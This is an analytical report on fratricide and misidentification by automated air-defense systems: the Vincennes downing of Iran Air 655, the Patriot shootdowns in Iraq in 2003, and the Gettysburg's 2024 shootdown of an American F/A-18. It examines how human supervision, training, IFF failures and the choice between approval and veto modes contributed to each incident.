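American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. Iranian gunboats had fired on the Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and at 10:13 Iranian time the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, from an airfield that Iran's military also used, and flew toward the fight. The cruiser's crew had heard that Iran had just moved F-14s to that airfield and that an attack was possible over the July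 4 weekend. They also knew what had happened to the Stark. At about 10:20 one of the cruiser's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat center.

The times below come from Fogarty's reconstruction, which had to estimate some of them. Distances are in nautical miles from the cruiser.

| Iranian time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported aloud | What Rogers decided |
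|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New track over the runway, 47 miles away, at 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" | Nothing yet; he is directing the gunfight |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian IFF code only | A possible F-14 with a military IFF code | To have the crew keep warning it by radio |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | To the admiral: an F-14, which the ship will engage at 20 miles. In the combat center: "possible COMAIR," meaning an airliner | To fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
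| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Further warnings, with no answer | To hold fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Descending and speeding up | To fire, in the last half of the minute |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Still descending | Turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | First missile away | |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | | |

The first missile, an SM-2, hit at 10:24:43 after 21 seconds in the air. During those seconds, the crew might have stopped it by switching off the radar beam that guided it, but nobody gave the order.

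Rogers first heard that the aircraft might be a threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He thought he couldn't wait much longer because his missiles became less reliable against a target inside 10 miles, an Iranian aircraft could launch a Maverick missile from as far as 13 miles, and this one was covering more than six miles a minute.

### People fired the missiles

In the mode Aegis was in, it could fire only after Rogers turned a key and two other people pressed the right buttons. The officer controlling the ship's air defenses kept pressing "engage" when the console was prompting him to select a weapon. Another operator asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles, and the software blocked each request because the officer had not finished authorizing it. The officer pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key, and the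 operator authorized the launch eleven seconds later. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was broken, and the crew had set the other to automatic but with "hold fire" on.

An operator also made the identification by hand, entering "assumed enemy" under a standing instruction about aircraft coming from Iran. The published doctrine statement for automatically labeling aircraft as enemies applied only to objects flying at 1,150 knots or more, three times the airliner's speed.

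Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But an automatic mode could also have shot down the airliner. The plane had already been mislabeled as an assumed enemy, so a system set to engage any assumed enemy within 10 miles would have fired on it.

### A stray signal and a descent that never happened

The F-14 report began with a real radio signal. Any aircraft can send the IFF replies that airliners use, called Mode III, but Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for it. When Flight 655 took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his console and pointed his IFF equipment at it. The selection followed the aircraft, but the distance from which the equipment accepted replies had to be changed by hand, and he left it set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals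 traveled unusually far in that day's weather, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have replied with Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. Aegis linked only the airliner's civilian code, 6760, to the track.

The reported descent is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on details of contacts over the ship's internal circuit, reported that the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet a mile and gaining speed, although his console showed it climbing steadily. He feared that the officers absorbed in the gunfight were forgetting the aircraft, so he repeated the warning at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was yelling. Fogarty judged that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45, 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. Some operators remembered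 a descent starting much earlier, and the investigators could not reconcile all the accounts.

Fogarty asked the Navy's medical corps for help, and a psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which someone under stress has already decided what is happening and unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 ignore repeated warnings. An attacking F-14 might well dive and accelerate, so he perceived a dive. His reports then persuaded the people around him. Rogers had moved his most trusted air warfare officer, Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, to a seat beside his own, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the air operators. The coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to lead the team himself, so nobody between him and Lustig was likely to correct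 him.

Fogarty wrote only that this "may have" played a major role, and he also offered a more mundane explanation. At 12 miles the airliner was at 12,370 feet. As it came closer, the distance fell to 11 and then 10 miles while the altitude kept rising, so someone who heard only the distances could have taken them for thousands of feet. The coordinator could also have swapped the two readings himself. Several people misremembered the aircraft as being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired; it fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

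Someone may also have confused the airliner with another aircraft because its track number changed. The Vincennes first labeled it 4474, and the frigate USS Sides labeled it 4131. Aegis combined the two tracks under 4131. A British destroyer then used 4474 for a friendly aircraft flying at 448 knots over the Gulf of Oman. Two of the Vincennes's operators remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which the airliner never approached. Fogarty established that no other aircraft shared the number 4131, but someone could still have called up the old number, as one operator did for five seconds.

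### Whether Rogers acted reasonably

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had, that no American had been negligent, and that nobody deserved discipline. Crowe agreed and put most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as a threat even without the false IFF report, because it would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile." Crowe also doubted that the reported descent was decisive, but Crist thought it may have been pivotal.

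If Crist was right, Lustig could have saved the airliner by glancing at his console, which showed the correct altitude, but he passed on the wrong one without checking. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named Lustig as the officer the investigation faulted for this. Crist's endorsement included an administrative censure of one officer, but a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum issued with the report ordered the censure withdrawn.

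If Crowe was right, the trouble lay more in the rules, because the airliner had few ways to show that it was harmless. The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, unless an aircraft showed hostile intent. But the task force's instructions labeled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. They also warned that a suicide attack would probably come from a craft behaving normally until the last moment, so nobody was reassured by a steady climb along an airway, among many other harmless flights. Crowe wrote that proof that the aircraft was unconnected with the gunboats "never came," and requiring such proof made uncertainty a reason to fire.

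The pilot could have answered the radio or turned away, but five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners would not answer, according to the task force's own briefing for arriving ships. The cruiser's three warnings on the civilian distress frequency addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft at a stated course and speed. Fogarty accepted that pilots couldn't tell from such calls which aircraft the ship meant, and thought this pilot was probably too busy with air traffic controllers to be listening. Crowe called the failure to listen negligent. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered that the instruction to treat every Iranian track as an assumed enemy be corrected.

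Other critics blamed the ship's displays and the crew's preparation. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude, and both Fogarty and Crowe wanted that changed. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline schedule but found no flight listed for that time, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and Flight 655 was late. Shuger, who had served in the Gulf with the Navy, objected in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?* that the crew had not posted the schedule on a status board or stored it in the computers beforehand. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*, Carroll, a former carrier group commander, argued that putting a ship built for the open ocean into a "lake" made most of its special abilities irrelevant. Crowe answered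 that Iran's Silkworm missiles were the worst threat in the area and that an Aegis cruiser was the best defense against them.

The harshest criticism of Rogers came from Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides. In an article that the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported in 1989, Carlson wrote that the Vincennes had earned the nickname "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint "was not her long suit." The charge is most convincing about the gunfight. Rogers had taken the ship north at high speed to confront the boats, and Fogarty found that it entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement, though an unclassified version of his report left that finding blank. Rogers's own decisions therefore caused some of the time pressure and some of his distraction. He showed more restraint toward the aircraft. Although Lustig asked to fire, Rogers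 let it pass the 20-mile mark because the ship had detected no military radar from it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*, Rogers defended the decision to fire and said that the Iranians bore most of the blame. Iran later sued at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace.

### What the admiral knew

Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the task force from USS Coronado, which was docked in Bahrain. At 10:21 Lustig told him by radio that an Iranian F-14 was closing and that the Vincennes would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. When Lustig asked if he concurred, Less said yes but told the ship to warn the aircraft first.

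Rogers didn't strictly need an answer, because the rules let the commander on the scene declare an aircraft hostile when there was no time to consult. The message was close to a UNODIR, except that Lustig also asked for a reply. The aircraft was 28 miles away and covering about six miles a minute, so it would reach the 20-mile mark in about 80 seconds. Rogers then held fire, which roughly doubled the time before launch. Less agreed within the first minute, before the descent reports that Crist considered pivotal. Fogarty's timeline contains no further exchange between him and Rogers about the aircraft before the launch.

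Fogarty listed what Less had considered: the Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14 and reported it inbound, and Less had told the ship to warn it. Less couldn't see the track himself to check the ship's reports, because his data link was not working. Rogers was also the anti-air warfare commander for the whole task force. Under composite warfare, that is the officer an admiral would normally ask whether a ship had identified an aircraft correctly.

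Less had one useful document that didn't depend on the ship's radar, an airline schedule his staff had sent out five days earlier. It listed Flight 655 on Sundays at 9:50. But the staff kept schedules in the operations office and had not plotted them in the room where Less was following events. Finding the flight and realizing that it might be half an hour late would have taken much of the 80 seconds.

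The same weakness existed within the ship. Crist described Rogers's way of running the combat center as "command by negation." Rogers left the air picture to Lustig, did not routinely read the console data himself, and kept only the decision to fire. Lustig in turn relied on the coordinator. Lustig was also responsible for notifying Less by radio, and Fogarty concluded that this duty had reduced his ability to check the target.

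A veto like Less's can stop a captain whose own account of the situation doesn't justify firing. Less had used his authority this way earlier that morning, when Rogers asked to fire on the gunboats and Less first wanted confirmation that they weren't leaving. Rogers's crew replied that the gunboats were closing in, and Less gave permission two minutes later. But that answer also came from the Vincennes, and Less would have had no way to know if it had been wrong.

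More listeners would not necessarily have helped. When the coordinator told the carrier USS Forrestal that the track was an F-14, the carrier replied that it also held the track, which could have sounded like confirmation. But the Forrestal's radar plane never detected the airliner with its own sensors. It showed the track only because other ships were sending it over the data link. The Elmer Montgomery, five miles from the cruiser, never detected the airliner on radar.

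A working data link in Bahrain might have helped more. The Vincennes was automatically transmitting the airliner's correct altitude, 8,500 feet at 10:21 and 10,500 feet at 10:23, while its crew said the plane was diving. Less's staff could have seen the climb, but it would have meant little to them unless someone had also told them that the crew thought the plane was descending.

### The other captain

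The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and was tracking the airliner with its own radar. Carlson decided the aircraft was no threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was sending out no military radar signals, and earlier flights had behaved the same way. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane to the west. Two of his crew had recognized a civilian flight and remembered telling the officer running the combat center, who didn't remember hearing it. Another man there described growing excitement and yelling about an airliner. Carlson did not learn until minutes after the crash that his specialists had correctly identified the civilian code, according to a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute.

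Carlson had concluded that the aircraft was harmless to the Sides, which did not mean he had concluded that the Vincennes was about to shoot down an airliner. He could not veto Rogers's decision to fire, and at about 10:21 the surface warfare commander had put the Sides under Rogers's tactical control. An officer aboard the Sides heard the cruiser report an F-14 over the task force's radio net, but Fogarty's timeline does not record anyone on the frigate contradicting the report on that net.

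Less could have asked the crew of the Sides what they saw. He probably had time for one question, but he might not have received a clear reply, because the crew were themselves unsure who had told whom. The U.S. Naval Institute's case study also describes an episode on June 2, a month earlier, in which headquarters did overrule the Vincennes after the captain of another ship objected.

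## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

When American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, some US Army crews had set Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, to fire without a command from them. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the crew had to press several buttons to launch a missile. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The pilot of an American F-16 also attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his jet. The British inquiry found that a crew chose to fire at the Tornado after their software misidentified it. In the F/A-18 case, an officer gave an order intended only to ready the system, which then fired by itself.

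### How a battery classifies a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits. Its software, like that of Aegis, compares each track with stored criteria and may label it an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. The crew sees a symbol for the result.

What happens next depends on the mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes, semi-automatic and automatic. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. During the 2003 war, commanders improvised a third arrangement by keeping the launchers on standby, and the Army later added a control called Weapon Safe.

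| Setting | What happens when the software identifies an incoming missile | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The battery waits for an operator to authorize the shot | Approval |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The battery fires unless an operator stops it | Veto |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Nothing fires until someone makes a launcher ready, and then it fires by itself | Approval, but through an order that sounds like a preparation |
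| Weapon Safe (added after the war) | The battery waits for an operator's explicit consent | Approval |

An operator can also abort a missile in flight. Otherwise, the crew has few ways in automatic mode to influence how the software chooses and engages targets. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the software's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have had few friendly aircraft to hit at that height, and a mistaken shot would have been a minor worry in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes where friendly jets fly.

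When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left operators too little time to work through each engagement. The Army left the war with great confidence in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Patriot among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

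### The Tornado, March 23

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. local time, just after it began its descent, a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. They launched, as their self-defense rules allowed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes, including the missile's flight.

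The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known Iraqi threat. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

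IFF failed on both the battery and the aircraft. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, which might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The air force had a procedure for returning with a broken IFF set, but the crew could follow it only if they knew the set was broken.

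The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF set.

US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but they also listed Patriot's criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as contributory factors. The British account is more useful for preventing a repeat, because transponders will sometimes fail, and a crew that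 treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy will eventually fire at a friendly aircraft.

### The F-16, March 24

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but caused no reported casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the pilot believed the battery was an enemy one.

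The Patriot battery had labeled the F-16 hostile but did not fire. The Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the radar lock as preparation for a launch that the pilot averted by shooting first. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gave a more alarming account, in which the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the battery could fire unless someone vetoed the launch, and nobody was there to do so. But StrategyPage gave no source for the story, and a battery on automatic should have fired at an aircraft it had labeled hostile unless the pilot's missile arrived first.

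The IFF failure is equally uncertain. StrategyPage reported a suspicion that faulty software made Patriot ignore friendly IFF signals in both the Tornado and F-16 cases. The British inquiry contradicts this for the Tornado, which probably wasn't sending any signals, and that makes the explanation doubtful for the F-16 too. Press accounts don't establish how long either the pilot or the battery had to decide.

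Other pilots had already begun to treat friendly batteries as a threat. According to the analyst Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*, several responded to a Patriot lock by releasing chaff, maneuvering hard and calling a radar plane to have the battery drop the lock. They were asking someone else to veto a shot that the battery's crew might not stop. Montgomery quotes a pilot who was glad that nobody had been hurt on March 24 and that the Army had one less radar to target aircraft with.

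### The F/A-18, April 2

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before launch, so some batteries put their launchers on standby. With these batteries still in automatic mode, the software could identify and select a target but had no launcher ready to fire.

On April 2 two Navy F/A-18s were flying south past Karbala after bombing Baghdad. An American radar plane was tracking them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but listed them as unknown and did not link its tracks to the radar plane's, according to the research organization CNA (2018). Then one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's command center accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading toward itself and the unit it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*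 (2004) quotes the investigation's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident." The match would have justified more confidence only if the two batteries had been unlikely to make the same mistake.

The tactical director at the command center ordered the launchers brought to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The Patriot system fired within seconds. According to CNA, the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. Lieutenant Nathan White, who was killed flying one of the jets, had radioed that he saw two launches and had tried to evade the missiles, but they hit in less than ten seconds, according to his father in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

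The Washington Post reported that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the more precise summary quoted by NBC News, the center ordered the battery "to launch status," the procedures for doing this "were violated," and two interceptors launched. This fits Hawley's and CNA's accounts, in which a person changed a setting and the machine fired. The standby rule had replaced a veto with a kind of approval, which the director gave without knowing it.

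Hawley and CNA disagree about what the software had detected. CNA wrote that it misclassified White's jet as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3 that turns on its own seeker near the target, searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft. A false track has no transponder to answer, so IFF could not have exposed the error if Hawley is right. The radar plane's identification could have exposed the misclassification CNA describes, but only if someone had checked.

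An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. Based on the timing given by White's father, the director would have had less than ten seconds to notice an unexpected launch, realize that the track was false and order the abort. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

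### Four thousand friendly flights for each enemy missile

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board found that it had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did damage. Patriot was not assigned to shoot down aircraft, although it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

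But the nine missiles came during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to one enemy missile. About 60 Patriot units were watching, so they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error could endanger a friendly aircraft, and when real missiles are so scarce, a few errors can make up a large share of all the targets.

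Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18 percent) hit friendly aircraft. Across 41,000 sorties, those two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000, which might reassure a pilot before takeoff. An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs the 18 percent figure, because it measures how often the targets Patriot fired at were friendly.

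The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had properly fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the radar planes shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone." The Army had chosen a largely automatic way of operating and trained crews to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and protecting returning aircraft with measures such as safe corridors.

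### Why a supervisor who rarely acts is a weak safeguard

Giving the crew more control helps only if they can use it. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He wanted the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns, and Hawley led the work that followed.

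Hawley argued that automation had changed the operator's job without making it easier. Operators who once ran each engagement now mostly watched the software do it, and people are bad at watching closely for hours when nothing happens. When something went wrong, they had to work out what was going on before they could judge whether to intervene. Over time, they also lost skills they no longer used, and routine work gave them little practice with the unusual cases in which they were most likely to need those skills.

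The Army had made this worse by reducing its crews' experience and training after 1991. According to Hawley's 2007 report, it taught air battle operations as a series of drills, much as it taught equipment setup. Crews that performed the drills well thought they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries and in the battalion command center.

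Crews also didn't know that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Tests had shown the problem, but training and operating procedures didn't cover it. An operator who believes that the software doesn't confuse aircraft with missiles has no reason to spend a spare minute checking. In Hawley's view, automation with a poorly trained crew is in practice full automation, and the official requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. The Tornado case suggests that requiring approval doesn't solve this problem, since by the British account the crew had to decide to fire, and they decided as their training and the software had led them to.

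In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode, so his argument isn't simply hindsight. A senior member of the investigating team told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." Still, two shootdowns can't show how much better a well-trained crew would have done, especially in the F/A-18 case, where there was so little time.

### Hawley's remedies and the Army's changes

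Hawley wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the software and when to check it. He recommended training them on difficult and misleading cases, with expert instructors and repeated practice aimed at particular weaknesses. He also wanted crews to stay in the job for the several years it takes to become good at it. Developers, he thought, should test the equipment and its operators together while they could still change the design.

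The first response was much blunter. After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in combat, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to request authorization. Luckily, no more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. The Air Force still held this authority over firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

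Weapon Safe was a more careful change. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, without the drawbacks of keeping launchers on standby. If the batteries near Karbala had had it, an order to make the launchers ready would not have fired anything. But the director would still have had to decide whether to fire at the track, which two batteries and the command center all believed was a missile.

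The Army also improved communication links, the lack of which had isolated the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) described satellite radio links from battalion command centers to higher headquarters, and software that better identified aircraft and matched tracks from different sensors. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications.

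The Army did less to change training. Hawley's team demonstrated his methods with an operational unit and reported good results by its own criteria. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new way of teaching. By 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and soldiers still moved on before becoming proficient. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

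### Whether anyone could do the operator's job

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defense systems and studied several failures, including the Patriot shootdowns and Iran Air Flight 655. They argued that militaries had gradually automated so many tasks that operators were left with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." An operator has little to do for most of a shift, but may suddenly have only seconds to find a mistake in a complicated system's output. Bode and Watts also thought that each new system made this arrangement seem more normal, although no government had openly decided it was acceptable.

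Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's choices instead of just trusting them. The director on April 2 did not meet the first condition, not realizing what an order to make launchers ready would do. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked much of what it needed to meet the second. Bode and Watts wanted international law to require all three. They considered rigorous training necessary but not sufficient, and Hawley partly agreed, saying it was in many respects unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of such a system.

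The main argument against insisting on human control is that a defender who waits may lose the ship or the site. Montgomery's warning about Aegis applies to Patriot too. The coalition feared that Iraq's missiles carried chemical warheads, and one that got through might have killed far more than three people. Hawley himself supported a high level of automation against a saturation attack, which could overwhelm operators who supervised too closely.

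CNA added that people in direct control of a weapon make the same kind of mistake. Of the 109 American casualties it counted in the 2003 fighting, 19 were from friendly fire, and only one of those, White, was attributable to a Patriot. In Afghanistan, misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused. CNA therefore recommended that people exercise more judgment earlier, when planning and when setting the conditions for a weapon's use, so that fewer decisions depend on the last few seconds.

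The case for automatic fire is much stronger against ballistic missiles than it was against the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and would probably have done better to wait. Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles, and requiring approval for everything else, would still rely on the system to classify targets correctly. The batteries near Karbala were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and they killed White because the system misclassified his aircraft as one.

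## USS Gettysburg and the jets it mistook for missiles, 2024

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on December 21, 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed close behind the second jet. The cruiser was responsible for air and missile defense for the Truman's strike group, and it worked under command by negation, so the admiral's staff could forbid its shots. Unlike Admiral Less, who had no data link in 1988 and depended on reports from the Vincennes, the staff worked aboard the carrier that was guiding the jets in. They still gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

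The Navy released its 152-page investigation report, heavily redacted, on December 4, 2025. Air Force Times published one of the fullest accounts of it. *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, by the Indian Air Force officer Shukla (2026), draws a detailed chronology from the report. The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time. Red Sea time was three hours ahead, which is why most accounts date the shootdown to December 22.

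### From the strike to the second missile

The Truman had entered the Red Sea a week earlier, and the Gettysburg followed on December 18. On the evening of the 21st, the group launched its first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. At 18:21 the carrier's radar plane, an E-2D Hawkeye, reported three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away. Soon after 20:00 it was tracking eight more threats, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets and tankers to help defend the group. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, later told investigators that the reassignment had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

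All the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51. Some patrolling fighters, the tankers and the radar plane were still in the air, and the fighters later received orders to return. At about the same time a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's combat center, and the ship prepared to land its helicopter, which required reducing its radar coverage.

At 23:23 the crew detected two incoming tracks and mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. An air warfare officer, the tactical action officer and Hodges handled the decision. At 23:24 the crew announced over the radio that they were engaging the first track and launched an SM-2, believing they were acting in self-defense. About 40 seconds later they launched another at the second track. Nobody had warned the helicopter, which was still on approach, and the glare of the first launch blinded its crew's night-vision goggles. The helicopter was still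 close by when the second missile launched.

The first jet was a tanker descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the launch and assumed the target was a drone, until the missile turned toward them. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion and the next launch, lit the afterburners and got ready to eject. The second missile's motor burned out before it reached them, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and exploded in the water.

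The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the second missile deactivated before impact, which might suggest that someone on the cruiser recalled it. But the aircrew said the missile ran out of fuel and narrowly missed. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

### Why friendly jets looked like missiles

The cruiser's crew had little practice working with the carrier. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air defense team attending the strike briefing. The crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.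 They did not know when aircraft would leave and return, and by 23:23 they believed every friendly aircraft had landed.

Working equipment could have corrected the crew's errors, but the Gettysburg's had been failing for weeks. Its IFF (identification friend or foe) set failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before the shootdown, against a design standard of zero. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and each time the crew reset it without telling their superiors, which broke the strike group's standing orders. The watch that had just come on duty did not know about the malfunction. Link 16, the radio network over which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, was also down on the cruiser from about 18:00 until just after 21:00.

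A broken IFF set is most dangerous when the crew thinks it works. Suppose that missiles never answer an IFF query and that friendly aircraft fail to answer a fraction f of the time. After a track gives no reply, the odds that it is a missile are

odds after silence = odds before × 1/f

If f is 1 percent, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100. If half the replies are getting lost, silence only doubles them. The crew's belief that every friendly aircraft had landed also raised the odds they started from. The numbers here are illustrative:

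| Missiles to friendly aircraft among unidentified tracks | Friendly replies that fail | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 to 9 | 1% | 92% |
| 1 to 1 | 1% | 99% |

Under the assumptions in the last row, shooting looks almost obviously right. The first row may be closer to the conditions that night, and under its assumptions the same silence is weak evidence. The crew in the combat center could have mistaken the first situation for the last without misreading a screen, just by being wrong about their equipment and about who was still flying.

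The investigation nevertheless found "multiple data points" that should have told the crew the jets were friendly. One may have been speed, since the first jet was flying at 300 knots (about 154 meters a second), roughly half the speed of a typical subsonic anti-ship missile.

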